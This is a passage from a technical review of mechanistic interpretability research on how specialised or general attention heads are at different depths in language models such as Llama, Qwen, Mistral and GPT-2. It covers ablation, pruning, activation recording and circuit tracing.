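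This relies on two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for a given task. If $k$ heads out of $N$ matter, the number of runs needed in theory is on the order of $k \log(N/k)$, which is about 27 for five heads out of 1,024, up to a constant factor. Additivity means that removing several heads does roughly as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone. If removing one head lowers the score by 20 points and removing another lowers it by 10, removing both should lower it by about 30.

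Additivity fails when heads can substitute for each other. Removing either of two heads that do the same job might not lower the score at all, while removing both lowers it by 30 points, and the regression would treat that interaction as noise. The method is therefore better at finding heads without a substitute. For mathematics, at least, interactions seem to matter little. ProxySPEX, a related method that estimates them, found five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for the simpler method. The comparison is a little uneven, since ProxySPEX used more runs but searched only layers 14 to 16.

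### Heads for one task

Switching off five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points, from 78.5% to about 38%. Switching off five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Switching off the mathematics heads also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a separate set of arithmetic problems, so their effect is not limited to the style of one dataset. The same change lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point on average across four general tests: HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (science questions) and MMLU.

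Bair and colleagues also checked whether zero ablation exaggerated the damage. The drop was 36.3 points with mean ablation and 40.6 with zero ablation, so most of the damage comes from losing what the heads compute from the particular text.

The two most important heads are L15H13 and L16H21 (head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16, counting from zero). Removing both lowers performance by about 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had found in 2024 that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. The two heads are necessary but far from sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

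The results for code are similar but less certain. Removing five code heads lowered accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, by 11.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 49.0 points in Qwen 2.5 3B, with small losses on the general tests. But all four general tests have fixed answers, while MBPP and the second code test, HumanEval, require the model to write whole programs. A head that helps with any long piece of writing could therefore look like a code head. This objection applies less to the mathematics heads, because the arithmetic problems need only a short answer. In Qwen 2.5 14B, MBPP accuracy fell from 36% to exactly zero in every run, which could reflect broken output as much as a lost skill.

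### Heads for many tasks

Some heads turned up in the searches for several tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and removed them from the task-specific lists before measuring the effects above. Five of the six models have at least one universal head. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when one such head is switched off.

| Model and head | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
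|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, L1H29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

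Switching off L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B has the most dramatic effect. On GSM8K, the model often repeats one sentence of its working. On MBPP, it answers every question with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. Both are general failures to produce coherent output, which supports the idea that the head does something basic.

The name "universal" is still too strong. Switching off L1H29 has almost no effect on swearing or rhyming, perhaps because those tests require little more than a few words. L0H27 in Qwen 2.5 14B barely affects the general tests and seems closer to a code head. Switching off L1H31 in Llama 3.1 8B lowers the ARC Challenge score by 32.8 points but the MMLU score by only 0.2, although both are multiple-choice tests. The standard testing software scores MMLU by the letter of the answer and ARC by its full text, so this head may matter for full-text answers but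 not for letters.

It is also unclear what these heads contribute. L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the token that marks the start of the text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help set up attention sinks, which are tokens that receive surplus attention from later heads. If so, removing L0H31 would disturb heads throughout the model even if it carried no information about language. Mean ablation would help settle this, but the published check covers only the mathematics heads.

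Late layers might contain general heads that this search would miss. A head that lowered the score on every task by two points when switched off would rarely reach the top five for any of them. Circuit studies, which can detect smaller contributions, have found shared heads in higher layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identified three heads that Llama 3.2 3B uses for all six tasks studied, in layers 4, 9 and 15 of 28.

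### Where the specialised heads are

Bair and colleagues ran four versions of their search on Llama 3.1 8B, two greedy and two using compressed sensing. Five heads appeared in all four sets of results: L15H13 and L16H21 for mathematics, L24H31 for code, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyming. The model's layers run from 0 to 31, so the mathematics heads are in the middle, the code head is about three quarters of the way up, the swearing head is about a third of the way up and the rhyming head is in the first layer.

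The rest of each top five varies a lot between searches. With 100 runs, the compressed-sensing method recovered only two of the ten mathematics heads that one-by-one testing ranked highest. Counting the listed heads in each layer would therefore be misleading, and the few heads that every search finds are better evidence.

The top-ranked rhyming head is a clear exception to the depth claim, since it is in the first layer. Switching it off lowered the rhyming score by 18.6 points and the general test score by 0.2. A plausible reason for its position is that rhyme depends on how words are spelled and pronounced, and the first layer receives the token vectors before any other layer has changed them.

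The mathematics heads aren't always in the middle layers either. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top two heads for both GSM8K and arithmetic are in layers 14 and 16 of 28, much as in the larger Llama. But of the five mathematics heads listed for Qwen 2.5 7B, three are in the first layer, one in the second and one in layer 20. Switching off sets of heads found this way in that model lowered its score by 60.5 points on GSM8K and by only 1.0 on the general tests. One of the first-layer heads, L0H25, is also on the model's rhyming list, so it may be less specialised than it appears from the averages.

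The two smaller Llama models are another exception. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing L0H14 cut MMLU accuracy by 36.7 points, to about the 25% expected from guessing. It had a similar effect on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The average over the other tasks rose by 3.5 points. Removing L0H16 had much the same effect. So did removing L0H22 in Llama 3.2 1B, which lowered the average score by 20.8 points on the knowledge tests and by 1.8 points on the other tasks.

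These first-layer heads seem to be specialised for a format. L0H14 has almost no effect on ARC Challenge, which also tests knowledge, so it may help the model handle lettered options. L1H31 in the 8B model shows roughly the reverse pattern, since it matters for ARC and not for MMLU. Bair and colleagues found no head like L0H14 in the 8B model and suggest that smaller models rely more on mechanisms shared across a format.

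### Grammar and human languages

Work on other tasks also finds specialised heads in early layers. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searches for the heads that Gemma-9B needs to tell correct examples from incorrect ones in three tasks: judging grammar ("that actress" against "that actresses"), checking sums, and checking the answers to short word problems. It looks for the smallest set of heads such that, when the whole set is switched off, switching any ten of them back on restores part of the lost performance.

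To measure performance, they trained a simple classifier on the model's final vector and recorded how often it separated correct from incorrect examples. For sums, the classifier scored 0.99 with the model intact and 0.55 without the most important quarter of the layers. Any ten heads had to restore at least a quarter of that difference, for a score of about 0.66. This threshold is fairly low, and the classifier tests whether the model's vectors contain the answer, not whether the model would give it.

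The grammar heads were mostly in layers 0 to 6. Word problems used heads in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20, while sums used heads throughout the model. The heads that appeared in almost every run for one task rarely did so for another. Grammar therefore seems to have its own early heads, which the depth claim would not predict. Agreement between neighbouring words may need little processing. Chowdhary and colleagues tested only one model, and the selected heads varied somewhat over their 20 trials, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact layers.

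Human languages give a mixed picture. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, scored every head in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B by its importance for predicting Wikipedia text in each of several languages. They gave each head a multiplier $m_h$ and calculated how a small change in it would affect the prediction loss $L$:

$$\text{Score}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|m_h \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

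The last factor is 1 when strengthening the head would reduce the loss and 0 otherwise, so only helpful heads score highly. Scoring the heads this way takes one forward and one backward pass over the text instead of a separate test for each head. It is less exact than removing heads, because a small change to a head can have a different effect from switching it off.

A few heads scored highly in every language. Switching these off in Llama-3.2-3B cut a measure of summary quality from 66.3 to 49.6, while removing the same number of random heads made little difference. Other heads mattered mainly for one language. Removing the Indonesian heads from the same model raised perplexity on Indonesian from 2.98 to 6.47, while removing random heads raised it only to 3.00. Liu and colleagues report that the high-scoring heads are mostly in the lower layers, and they chose both the general and the language-specific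 heads from this group. In their results, a head's depth is therefore a better guide to whether it is important than to whether it is general or language-specific.

Late layers have language-specific heads too. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, and found that the language-specific ones were most common in the final layers. The two findings are compatible if models do language-specific work in both early and late layers, first to process the input and again to select output words. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, also found late heads in Aya-23-8B that affected only English or only Hindi, but tested just the last dozen or so layers, so the study can't show whether such heads are more common in late layers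 than in early ones.

### Are late heads specialised, or do they just do little?

If removing a late head leaves most tasks unharmed, the head might be specialised for a task that nobody tested, or it might do very little. Several researchers who remove heads to make models faster favour the second explanation.

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, give a theoretical argument for it. They measure how alike the token vectors in a layer are by the average cosine similarity between pairs:

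$$\text{Sim}(H) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

A value near 1 means almost all the vectors point the same way. Queries and keys are linear functions of these vectors, so every query would match every key about equally well. The softmax would give every token nearly the same weight, and the head would average the values. If vectors grow more alike with depth, late heads lose the ability to pick out particular tokens.

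One experiment removed the query and key matrices from eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each token still passed through the value and output matrices, but it received no information from other tokens in those layers. The unmodified model averaged 65.6% on six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. Without attention in the top eight layers it scored 60.4%, and without attention in the bottom eight it scored 32.7%, which is close to guessing. Removing attention from eight layers chosen by another method, mostly in the middle of the model, gave 39.8%. Attention therefore seems to matter a great deal except fairly near the top.

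However, the theoretical explanation of plain averaging does not describe some late heads well. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measures how much attention each head gives to the start token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the heads that attend to it most are clustered in the deep layers. These heads concentrate their attention instead of spreading it evenly, though both studies may be right that many late heads contribute little.

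Sok and colleagues propose that the model has often finished processing the text's meaning by the deep layers, so heads that are no longer needed there attend mostly to the start token, which carries no meaning. Removing such heads one at a time hardly changed MMLU accuracy. Early layers differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, some early heads also attended strongly to the start token, but removing heads in these layers sometimes reduced accuracy. This fits the result for L0H31 and means that attention to the start token is a poor guide to a head's importance in early layers.

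### Telling an idle head from a specialised one

Average performance cannot distinguish a head that matters for one task from a redundant head. If removing a head lowers the score on one of 50 tasks by 40 points and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.8 points, almost the same as for a redundant head. Telling them apart requires separate results for each task, and the tasks must include the one that depends on the head.

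Liu and Liu improved their method by scaling down what remained of each pruned attention layer, choosing the scaling factors that gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 64.8% on MMLU without attention in its top eight layers, down from 65.3%. But its GSM8K score fell from 49.7% to 36.2%, and two code-completion scores fell from 68.7 to 14.5 and from 62.2 to 25.2.

The eight layers include layer 24, where Bair and colleagues found the leading code head, L24H31. This does not prove that the head caused the drop, since the layers contain 255 others and scores for summarising dialogue also fell by nearly half. But the results do show that late attention can matter a lot for code even when it looks dispensable on MMLU. Liu and Liu attribute the larger losses on tasks like GSM8K to errors that build up over long answers, which may well be part of the explanation.

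A specialised head can also be idle most of the time. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B, L16H25, that attends mainly to the start token on Wikipedia text but becomes active on code from GitHub. Removing it increases the prediction loss on code but not on Wikipedia text. The study reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer model with a single head, trained on sequences in which each of three special tokens is followed by a copy of the token before it. At a special token, the head attends to the token to be copied; otherwise it attends to the start token. The head would therefore seem useless if it were tested only on text without the special tokens.

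Whether late heads look inactive also depends on how researchers define "inactive". In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 definitions in 14 models, switching off a different set of heads for each input. The best definition overall used the average length of a head's output vector relative to others in its layer. Across their definitions, they could switch off about 12% of heads on average and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The definition based on attention to the first token identified fewer than 5% of heads.

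They also located the inactive heads in one OLMo-2 model. The heads that were inactive as judged by attention to the first token were mostly in late layers on MMLU, with more than 60% of heads inactive in layer 23. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, many were in early layers, with more than half of heads inactive in layer 3. The pattern across layers was similar on all three datasets tested when inactivity was judged by output length instead. An apparent concentration of inactive heads in late layers may therefore partly reflect the dataset and the measure. The 12% figure does not mean that 12% of heads are never useful, because the heads were chosen afresh for each input.

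Removing heads in groups can reveal damage that removing them one at a time misses. Sok and colleagues measured how much each head in Qwen3-4B attended to the start token on MMLU questions, then removed the 12.5% that attended to it most, leaving the first and last layers intact. MMLU accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma-3-12B lost much less, keeping 93% of its GSM8K accuracy. Some of the heads removed from Qwen3-4B may be inactive on MMLU but active on GSM8K, which would make them specialized for mathematics. Others may be backups that matter only when several heads are removed. Measuring the same heads' activity on GSM8K, then testing the model on it with one head removed at a time, would help distinguish these cases.

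## Recording what heads do at each depth

Researchers can avoid the side effects of deleting neurons and switching off heads by leaving the model intact and recording what each head reads and writes. These recordings give the depth claim some support. Early heads mostly do work that nearly any text requires, while heads that matter mainly for code, arithmetic or foreign languages tend to be in the middle and upper layers. But there are exceptions, and a recording can't show that the model depends on what a head is doing.

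### From BERT to decoder models

Much of the early work on attention heads used BERT, a 2018 model from Google that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that follow particular relations, such as grammatical dependencies or two mentions of the same person. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites this as early evidence that heads have distinct functions. Also in 2019, Voita and colleagues found that the most important heads in the encoders of translation models attended to the previous token, and that many other heads were redundant.

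Other researchers used probing, which tests what information a layer's vectors contain. They kept the model fixed and trained a small classifier to predict, for example, each word's part of speech from one layer's vectors. Nelson Liu and colleagues did this for a wide range of language tasks in 2019 and found that the middle layers of transformers usually transferred best. Higher layers were steadily more specialised for the original training task in older recurrent networks, but not in transformers. This result already counted against the simplest version of the depth claim.

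However, a layer's vectors contain everything that the layers below have added, so this result is weak evidence about what the middle layers' own heads do. The vectors there may transfer best because the early layers' processing is complete and the late layers have not yet turned the residual stream into a prediction of the next word. Later studies of decoders have mostly looked at individual heads instead of whole layers. At least one found a similar rise and fall, with the most abstract heads about three quarters of the way up.

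### Tracing a prediction back through the model

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed a way to find the components behind any single prediction. They treat the model as a graph in which each node is a token's vector at some layer, and each edge is something that a component adds to it. An attention head has one edge for every token it reads from, and a feed-forward layer has a single edge. The method has four steps:

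1. Run the model once and store its activations.
2. Start from the last token's vector at the top of the model.
3. Score every edge that leads into that vector, and keep those above a threshold such as 0.01.
4. Move down to the vectors at the other end of the kept edges, and repeat until the paths reach the input.

The score depends on how close an edge's vector is to the sum it helps to form. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

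$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose three components write (5, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −1). Their sum is (4, 2), which has a length of 6. The first vector is at a distance of 2 from the sum, so its proximity is 4. The second is at a distance of 3, so its proximity is 3. The third is at a distance of 9, so its proximity is zero. The importances are therefore 0.57, 0.43 and 0. The third component gets no credit even though it changed the sum considerably, so this method can miss heads whose job is to cancel something.

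The method is fast because it needs no interventions. It took 5 seconds on 50 examples of a word puzzle, while an automated method that repeatedly replaces activations took 8 minutes. This speed let Ferrando and Voita study ordinary text instead of a few carefully built prompts.

On 1,000 sentences of web text, both attention heads and feed-forward layers in Llama 2 7B were more active at the bottom of the model than higher up, except for the last feed-forward layer, which had a very high importance score. The paper's interpretation is that the lower layers extract general information and the upper layers do finer, more specialised work. That may be right, but the score measures each update as a share of its sum with the residual stream. If the residual stream grows as layers add to it, an update of the same size scores lower in a high layer than in a low one, which could explain some of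 the decline.

A separate result fits their interpretation better. Ferrando and Voita recorded the importance of every component for each token and plotted tokens with similar patterns of importance close together. The patterns depended more on the current token than on the next one. For function words such as prepositions, the pattern largely revealed the part of speech. Nouns and verbs were harder to separate, probably because handling them depends more on context.

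On this text, previous-token heads, which take most of their information from the token just before, were nearly always the most important heads in their layers. Subword-merging heads, which pass information from a word's first token to its later ones, were among the most important in the lower layers. Subword merging closely matches the mechanism the 2023 author had guessed at for early heads.

Subword-merging heads can be useful for every task while being inactive on most tokens. Models need them for any text with long or rare words, whatever its subject, so these heads should look general in a comparison between code and prose. But they matter only for the second and later parts of a word.

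### Heads that become important for one kind of text

Ferrando and Voita then compared web text with code, simple arithmetic, and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some heads that were unimportant on web text were very important for one of the other kinds of input. The most important heads for addition, for example, were among the lowest scoring on web text. The important heads also differed between addition, code and non-English text. They found no heads for individual languages, only heads for non-English text in general, and suggest this may be because the training data contained too little of each language.

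They looked more closely at what four of these heads write. Two code heads, in layers 17 and 19 of 32, push the model towards programming and technology words such as "return", "Java" and "Xcode". Two heads for non-English text, in layers 13 and 23, push it towards words in various languages or names such as "Sydney". All four are in the middle or upper part of the model, which is consistent with the depth claim, but four hand-picked heads are a small sample.

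The importance of feed-forward layers also varied with the kind of text. The last one mattered much less for non-English text than for other kinds, and some had zero importance for addition and subtraction. The method can't fairly compare how general attention and feed-forward layers are, because it scores each feed-forward layer as a whole but scores each attention head separately.

Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, so the choice of comparison matters here, as it did for Python and other code. It also mattered in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year. Earlier researchers had compared prompts such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with prompts whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that nearly the same heads were important for both, because the model still had to avoid a year ending in 00. When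 the first year ended in 00, any completion was valid, and the heads for comparing numbers became less important.

### A summary of the surrounding text in the first layer

If early heads are general, they might supply a summary of the text that every task can use. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes one such mechanism in GPT-2 Small. Six of the twelve heads in the model's first layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text, and that attention depends fairly little on what each word is. Together they produce a rough summary of the text, which feed-forward neurons in the same layer use to detect its topic or style.

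The analysis splits a head's attention into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content. For a fixed current token at position $n$, the weight on token $x_i$ is approximately

$$a_{ni} = \frac{p_i \, c(x_i)}{\sum_{j \le n} p_j \, c(x_j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the attention that position $i$ would receive if all the tokens were identical, and $c(x_i)$ adjusts it for the token that is actually there. The denominator is what makes attention hard to analyse, because every word in the text affects it. But when $p$ is spread over hundreds of positions and $c$ doesn't vary much, the denominator is close to an average over many words, so it changes little within a text and usually not much between texts. Gibson therefore measured it on one sample text and treated it as a constant.

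With the denominator fixed, the effect of the six heads on a neuron is a simple sum over the text:

$$\text{input to neuron } k \approx \sum_i p_i \, w_k(x_i)$$

Here $w_k(x_i)$ is a fixed contribution from each word in the vocabulary. Suppose "colour" contributes +3 to a neuron, "color" contributes −3, and other words contribute nothing. If every position has a weight of 0.01, a passage with four uses of "colour" and one of "color" gives 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. Word order affects the sum only through each word's distance from the current token.

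One neuron that Gibson found works much like this. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "Britain" raise its activation, while "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or code. On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of about 0.95 with what the six heads contributed to such neurons. It was less accurate for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of very common words.

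In this example, general attention heads feed specialised feed-forward neurons. The six heads do roughly the same thing whether the text is about astronomy or written in Java, and only the neurons separate the topics. But the heads' output must contain information about code, or the code neuron couldn't detect it, so the heads may look general only because they carry many kinds of information at once.

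It is not clear how common the mechanism is. Gibson points out that Clark and colleagues had described similar heads in BERT, but the detailed analysis covers only one layer of one small model. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its token vectors, whereas Llama and Mistral rotate their queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, which makes position and content much harder to separate. Gibson also did not switch the six heads off, so it is unknown how much the model depends on the summary.

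A 2024 study of each head in GPT-2 Small gives some independent support. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, and examined the ten features that each of the 144 heads contributed to most. Head 8 of the first layer is one of Gibson's six heads, and six of its top ten features tracked the context, including one for text about cars.

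### Local reading early, long-range reading in the middle

The inspected features also change with depth. In the first four layers, most concern single tokens, pairs of tokens, particular verbs or fragments of names. Features for more complex grammar appear from layer 4, and layers 7 and 8 have features for reasoning and justification ("which", "believe", "just because"). The features are most abstract in layer 9, where one head's features concern actions related to eyes. In the last layer, the features mostly concern grammar and completing words or pairs of words, presumably because the model is about to choose a token. Simple features appear at every depth, and the grouping relied on a person's judgement.

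Heads change less with depth in Mistral 7B, a much larger model. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, November 2026) records the attention of all 1,024 of its heads as the model processes four novels. The paper sorts each head's attention by the kind of token that receives it, such as the previous token, an earlier occurrence of the same word, or a content word at least 65 tokens back. It has a separate category for attention sinks, which receive about 60% of all attention.

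Apart from the sinks, about half of the attention goes to the current token and the 64 before it, with a share between 48% and 57% in every group of layers. Distant content words receive 18 to 19% at every depth. On this measure, early heads don't focus much more on nearby tokens than late heads do.

The middle layers have more heads whose distant reading helps prediction. Oskin tested a simple rule for predicting the next token: find the earlier occurrence of the current word that certain heads attend to, and copy whatever followed it. With the 16 best heads, the rule agreed with the model's own prediction more often than any rule that chose the occurrence without attention. Selecting the heads separately on each half of the novels gave 13 in common, all in layers 15 to 22 of 32. Those eight layers contain about 30% of all heads that mainly read distant content words, only slightly more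 than the 25% that an even spread would give.

These middle heads seem to depend on early ones. Of 248 heads that rely on information other heads have written into the keys, 167 get their strongest input from a head in the first two layers. Those early heads put about half of their attention on the previous token, compared with about 2% for heads in general. Plausibly, early heads mark each token with the one before it, and middle heads use the marks to find matching passages. An early head that many later heads use in this way would be useful for many tasks. But the census inferred these connections by comparing weight matrices and did not test them by switching heads off.

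Ma and colleagues also report that the heads that retrieve information from the prompt are mainly in the middle layers. They divided 570 questions into 3,402 steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as retrieval, knowledge recall or calculation. They recorded the heads' outputs while six Llama, Qwen and Yi models answered. They then trained a classifier to identify the function from those outputs and scored each head by its contribution to the classifier's decision.

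*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for simple logic problems, with prompts such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". Splitting heads, which attend to the commas between statements, are most common in early layers. Transmission heads in the middle layers carry information to the end of each statement. Fact-retrieval heads, from the middle layers upwards, attend to the earlier words "True" and "False". When the prompt gave the facts first, Qwen3 8B had 66 splitting heads, 129 transmission heads and 175 fact-retrieval heads. The study first selected heads by the damage their removal caused and then classified them by their attention patterns, so it isn't purely observational.

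The three types are stages of one task, so their order doesn't show that early heads are more general. The splitting heads could well be useful wherever commas separate ideas, but Chen and colleagues tested them only on logic. The procedure also gave every selected head one of the three labels, so if some heads did something else, the roles would look more clear-cut than they are.

### Mathematics, code and safety

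The maps differ more on skills such as mathematics. Ma and colleagues found more mathematics heads in the higher layers. Bair and colleagues, who switched heads off, found that the two most important ones in Llama 3.1 8B were in layers 15 and 16, the middle of the model. The methods may be detecting different stages of the computation. Ma and colleagues recorded heads while the model was writing its answer, which for a calculation is often just a number. The output of a late head that helps to write digits could therefore be a very good sign that the model is answering a calculation, even if that head does none of the calculating. They also combined each head's output with the average for its layer, which may make it harder to distinguish a head from others in the same layer.

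Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, mapped four tasks in Qwen2.5 1.5B as part of a method for merging models. They measured $A_{h,t}$, the average size of what head $h$ adds to the residual stream on task $t$, and compared it with the head's average over all four tasks, $\mu_h$:

$$S_{h,t} = \frac{A_{h,t} - \mu_h}{\mu_h + \epsilon}$$

A head with outputs of size 3, 1, 1 and 1 on the four tasks has an average of 1.5, so it scores about 1 on the first task and −0.33 on the others. Li and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 20% of heads for each task. The heads for code and mathematics were concentrated in deeper layers, those for safety were more common in shallower layers, and those for following instructions were spread out. Li and colleagues do not treat this pattern as proof of where each skill is located.

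The safety result is the clearest exception to the depth claim among these maps. A harmful request may be recognisable from a few words, so heads could respond to it in early layers, much as the leading rhyming head in Llama 3.1 8B is in the first layer. Code and mathematics might depend more on information that earlier layers have to assemble. The study doesn't test either explanation.

The study by Li and colleagues also offers some indirect evidence that feed-forward layers are more task-specific than attention layers. Many heads were active on all four tasks, so ranking them by output size would mostly have picked general ones, and the study used a relative score instead. It could rank feed-forward neurons by the size of their contribution alone, because the most active 20% in each layer overlapped little between tasks. This agrees with the pruning results, in which feed-forward neurons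 usually separated tasks better. However, the study compared whole heads with single neurons, which are much smaller units.

The table summarises the maps of heads by depth.

| Study | Model | Measure | Depth pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and Voita | Llama 2 7B | Similarity of a head's output to the sum it joins | Most activity at the bottom; subword-merging heads low |
| Inspection of 144 heads | GPT-2 Small | Features that each head writes most strongly | Simple features early, most abstract in layer 9, grammar and completions last |
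| Oskin | Mistral 7B | Share of attention by type of token | Similar mix throughout; best long-range readers in layers 15 to 22 |
| Ma and colleagues | Six Llama, Qwen and Yi models | Contribution to a classifier of reasoning steps | Retrieval in the middle, mathematics higher |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Output size on one task relative to four | Code and mathematics deep, safety shallower, instructions spread out |
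| Chen and colleagues | Two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Attention pattern, among heads chosen by ablation | Splitting early, transmission in the middle, fact retrieval middle to late |

Findings agree best on the middle layers, where three studies using different methods find heads that fetch information from earlier in the text. They also agree reasonably well that early heads handle word fragments, neighbouring tokens and punctuation. The evidence for specialised late heads is thinner because it comes mainly from code and mathematics. Retrieval is useful for many tasks, so some of the most general heads may well be in the middle layers.

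### Heads with several jobs

Most heads don't fit a single label. In Mistral 7B, the median head gives only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common type of target. In GPT-2 Small, the inspectors judged that over 90% of heads do at least two different things. They found only 14 heads whose top ten features were all clearly related, and even those heads might have other roles among their lower-ranked features.

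A head that helps with several tasks isn't necessarily general. One head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small copies numbers that appeared earlier and also completes web addresses. It would look specialised if we compared web addresses with poetry, and shared if we compared web addresses with repeated numbers, although it may not help with most other tasks.

Heads labelled as retrieval heads can be fairly general in one model and more specialised in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues found that suppressing them cut accuracy on steps that required recalled knowledge to 33%, compared with 84% after suppressing random heads. Suppressing the heads chosen for knowledge recall cut it to 38%, so by this measure the retrieval heads mattered at least as much for recall. In Qwen3 8B, suppressing the retrieval heads harmed recall no more than suppressing random heads did.

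### Why activity does not prove that a head is needed

Each measure can overrate a head for a different reason. The relative score in *CASS* is the same for outputs of 3, 1, 1 and 1 as for outputs of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so a head that does almost nothing can rank as a specialist. A classifier can pick out a head because the model's current task can be predicted from that head's output, even if later layers don't use the output.

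The interventions by Ma and colleagues show that such scores can be misleading. For most functions, suppressing the highest-scoring heads did much more harm than suppressing the same number of random ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on retrieval steps was 8% with the highest-scoring heads suppressed and 85% with random heads suppressed. But in Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on calculation steps was 80% with the supposed mathematics heads suppressed and 70% with random heads suppressed. In Yi 1.5 6B, it was 44% either way. In those two models, the classifier found heads that were active in a distinctive way during calculation but were no more necessary for it than random heads.

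The logic study had mixed results as well. In Qwen3 14B, removing 64 heads of any one type greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, while removing 64 random heads did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing just eight heads of any type lowered accuracy to about 55%, and removing more had almost no further effect, so the test could not separate the three roles. Mistral 7B also did much worse when Chen and colleagues removed random heads. The attention patterns were recognisable in all of these models, but the evidence that different types of head do different jobs was good only for the two Qwen3 models.

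Recording what heads do is most useful for suggesting what to test. Researchers inspecting GPT-2 Small suspected from the features alone that a head in layer 10 performed two tasks. They then removed each head in that layer, one at a time, and measured the model's errors on repeated numbers and on web addresses. Removing the suspected head increased errors on both tasks far more than removing any other.

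## Comparing the circuits that different tasks use

Studying heads one at a time shows which tasks they matter for, but reveals little about how they work together. A circuit describes those interactions, so comparing circuits can show which stages of computation two tasks share. The comparisons so far don't fit either claim well. In GPT-2 Medium, the parts that different tasks share include late heads, and the circuits differ mainly in the middle layers. Whether feed-forward layers look general depends heavily on whether researchers count whole layers or single neurons.

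### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

The best-known circuit completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. They measured the model's preference by the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over many such sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

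The basic tool is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and store the activations. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one component's output with its output on the second prompt. If the logit difference falls, the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Wang and colleagues used a second prompt with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition of "John" that reveals the answer.

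A fall does not show whether a head affected the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching separates the two:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt with one head's output taken from the second prompt, and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what now reaches a chosen receiver, which can be the final scores or the queries, keys or values of a later head.
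4. Give the receiver that input in a last run on the original prompt, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the final scores. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and continued towards the input. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Layers (0 to 11) | Role in the example |
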